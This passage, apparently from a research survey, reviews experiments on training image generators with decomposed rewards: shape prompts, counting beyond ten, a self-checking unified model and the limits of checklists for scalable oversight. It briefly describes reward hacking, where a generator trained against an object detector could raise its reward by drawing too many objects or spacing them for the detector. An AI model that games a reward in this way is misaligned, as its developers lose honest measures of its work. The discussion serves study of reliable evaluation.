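Easy training teaches skills one at a time. On prompts harder than any in the easy set, it achieved 79% of complex training's gain in average credit for counts, but only 55% of the gain in how often every count in an image was right. For relations, the shares were 64% and 46%. A generator can become fairly reliable on each requirement and still often fail to meet them all in one image, so the training prompts need to combine requirements too.

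Some of what the generator learned from shapes carried over to ordinary objects. After the easy training, its GenEval score rose from 0.616 to 0.729, with gains of 0.150 on position and 0.103 on counting. That score is much lower than the 0.95 it reached when trained on GenEval's own reward, but the easy training didn't use the detector, so the generator could not have learned the detector's quirks. People preferred the trained model's images in 71.6% of comparisons on 160 ordinary prompts (95% interval 66% to 77%).

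The text-accuracy score also rose, from 0.476 to 0.587, although none of the training pictures contained lettering. The generator may have become better at following instructions in general, or it may have adopted a plainer style with letters that are easier for a recogniser to read. In one example from Li and colleagues, the trained model drew a vase as a flat shape without shading. Two automatic measures of appearance fell slightly but a third rose, so this one example is not enough to show a general loss of quality.

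Adding the shape prompts to training on a GenEval 2 reward restored the shading in that example. People preferred the combined version to the one trained on GenEval 2 alone in 58.6% of comparisons. An exact check can therefore be useful as part of a reward even though it does not measure realism. But Li and colleagues made every requirement checkable by restricting what a prompt could ask for. Their program found objects by following patches of uniform colour, so it could not find a red apple with a highlight on one side and a shadow on the other.

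### Counts past ten

Training on small numbers ("Are there exactly three apples?") has little effect on large ones ("Are there exactly 25 apples?"), although the questions look alike. Yue and Vance (*Same Layout, Different Count*, 2026) tested this by keeping the object and the starting noise fixed and changing only the number in the prompt. For numbers up to eight, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium usually drew more objects when the number was larger. Past ten, a larger number was about as likely to produce fewer objects as more.

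They then tested the version of the model that Liu and colleagues had trained on GenEval's counts of two to four. Their measure, exact lift, is how much more often a model draws exactly a given number of objects when the prompt asks for that number than when it asks for another. A model that always draws 12 objects therefore gets no credit for prompts that ask for 12. Training raised exact lift by 0.323 for counts of two to four but by only 0.017 for counts of ten to 16, a change that could be due to chance. Another version, trained with a GenEval 2 reward for counts of two to seven, gained 0.11 on those counts and 0.009 on counts of ten to 30.

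Liu and colleagues found that accuracy also rose for five and six objects, which is compatible with this. The skill extends to nearby numbers but fades before the number of objects gets large.

The generator can draw larger groups. Yue and Vance took a small picture of an object that the model had drawn, repeated it in a grid the requested number of times, covered the grid with noise and let the model finish the image. People found the right number in 59% of these images, compared with 4% when the number was only in the prompt. The model seems to lack the link between a large number word and the number of objects in the picture.

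This may explain why successes on small numbers do not help. In their experiments, changing only the fine detail of the starting noise changed the count of a large crowd about two thirds as much as changing the requested number did. If a picture has exactly 20 objects mostly because of the noise, rewarding it teaches the generator little about the word "twenty". Zhang and Liu's account requires successes to share a cause, which counts that are correct by chance may not do.

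None of these experiments used reinforcement learning on large counts, so they leave open whether small checks could help there. Evidence from another kind of training only partly addresses this gap. Yue and Vance fine-tuned the model on 1,653 of its own pictures of 12 to 30 objects, labeled by counting the objects. When people counted the objects in its pictures, the fine-tuned model matched large requested numbers no better than a version trained with shuffled labels.

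A reward for large counts would also need a reliable counter. When prompts asked FLUX.2 [klein], another open generator, for 25 objects instead of 12, people counted more objects in the images, but the detector Grounding DINO found fewer. A generator trained on such a detector could earn a higher reward by drawing too many objects, or by spacing them out so that the detector recognised more of them. People are not perfectly reliable either. The first two people to count each image gave the same number for only 50% to 82% of images, depending on the set.

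### A generator that checks its own images

Leike and colleagues' assumption that judging is easier than producing can also apply within one model. In *LatentUM*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a model that generates and interprets images, with separate parameters for each task. The generating half produces a sequence of visual tokens that describe an image's content, and the interpreting half can read these tokens directly. A separate decoder turns them into a picture only when someone wants to see it.

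For training, they split each prompt into multiple-choice questions. "Five black teddy bears" becomes one question about the number of bears, with choices from zero to ten, one about their colour and one about whether a teddy bear is present. The interpreting half gives each choice a probability, and the reward is the product of the probabilities of the right answers:

R = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_M

If the three probabilities are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the reward is 0.85. If the probability for the right number is only 0.10, the reward falls to 0.09. The interpreting half stays frozen, so the model cannot raise its reward by judging more leniently.

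On GenEval 2, the score that combines all of a prompt's requirements rose from 21.4 to 31.3. On GenEval, the overall score rose from 0.85 to 0.87, and the counting score rose from 0.72 to 0.85. So the model had been making mistakes that the part of it that interprets images could detect.

A version trained on GenEval's detector scored 0.92 on GenEval. Jin and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the detector, which rejects some correct images. Kamath and colleagues' audit makes this plausible, but the detector-trained version also had the advantage of being scored by the same kind of tool it was trained on. GenEval 2 has the opposite bias, because it uses a VLM to answer questions much as the interpreting half does in training. No people judged the images, so we can't tell from either benchmark how much of the improvement a user would notice.

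Self-checking is also limited by the interpreting half, which began as InternVL3.5-4B, a small VLM. The generator can't learn to correct an error that this model misses. The reward comes from the tokens, so it doesn't reflect distortions that the decoder introduces. The questions also favor some layouts, because they limit the count to complete objects that aren't partly hidden. Five bears standing apart would probably score higher than the same five in a pile.

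### Style, coherence and intent

These experiments improved skills that someone could define before seeing any image: which objects appear, how many, in what colours and where. The evidence for lettering is similar. Zhang and Liu found that training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on an OCR reward raised the share of images with exactly the right text from 19% to 64%. Of 42 texts that the original model never got right in 32 tries, the trained model got 37 right at least once.

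Style and coherence are harder to divide into parts. Each apple, the cup and the sign may look fine separately while the light falls on them from different directions. Huang and colleagues' questions about rendering quality come closest to testing whether a list of questions can cover these qualities, but human raters never compared the resulting model with one trained on a single score for the whole image.

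Checking whether an image matches the user's intent is a different problem, because the prompt may not state that intent. Someone who types "a purple bear" may want a toy or an animal. A language model can write many questions about the prompt, but it would have to guess which bear the person had in mind. Any verifier that has only the prompt would have to guess too, including a person or a VLM that judges the whole image.

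The best argument for small checks is that they don't have to cover everything. In group-relative training, a check only has to rank images from the same prompt correctly more often than not, and a preference reward or a penalty for change can keep the rest of the picture from getting worse. Whole-image judges have faults too, and Huang and colleagues' question lists mostly did better than a single score from the same judge. The position result is stronger evidence, because training with a tool that could not have judged the scene taught the generator an arrangement it had almost never produced.

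However, the developers found most of the missing checks by looking at whole pictures. They noticed the wooden horse on the tea table, the lettering on the napkin and the flat vase, and could then add a question or another reward. Scalable oversight is meant for work that people cannot inspect in this way. If nobody could recognise a bad picture, neither the checklist nor the training curve would reveal a defect that the checklist omitted.
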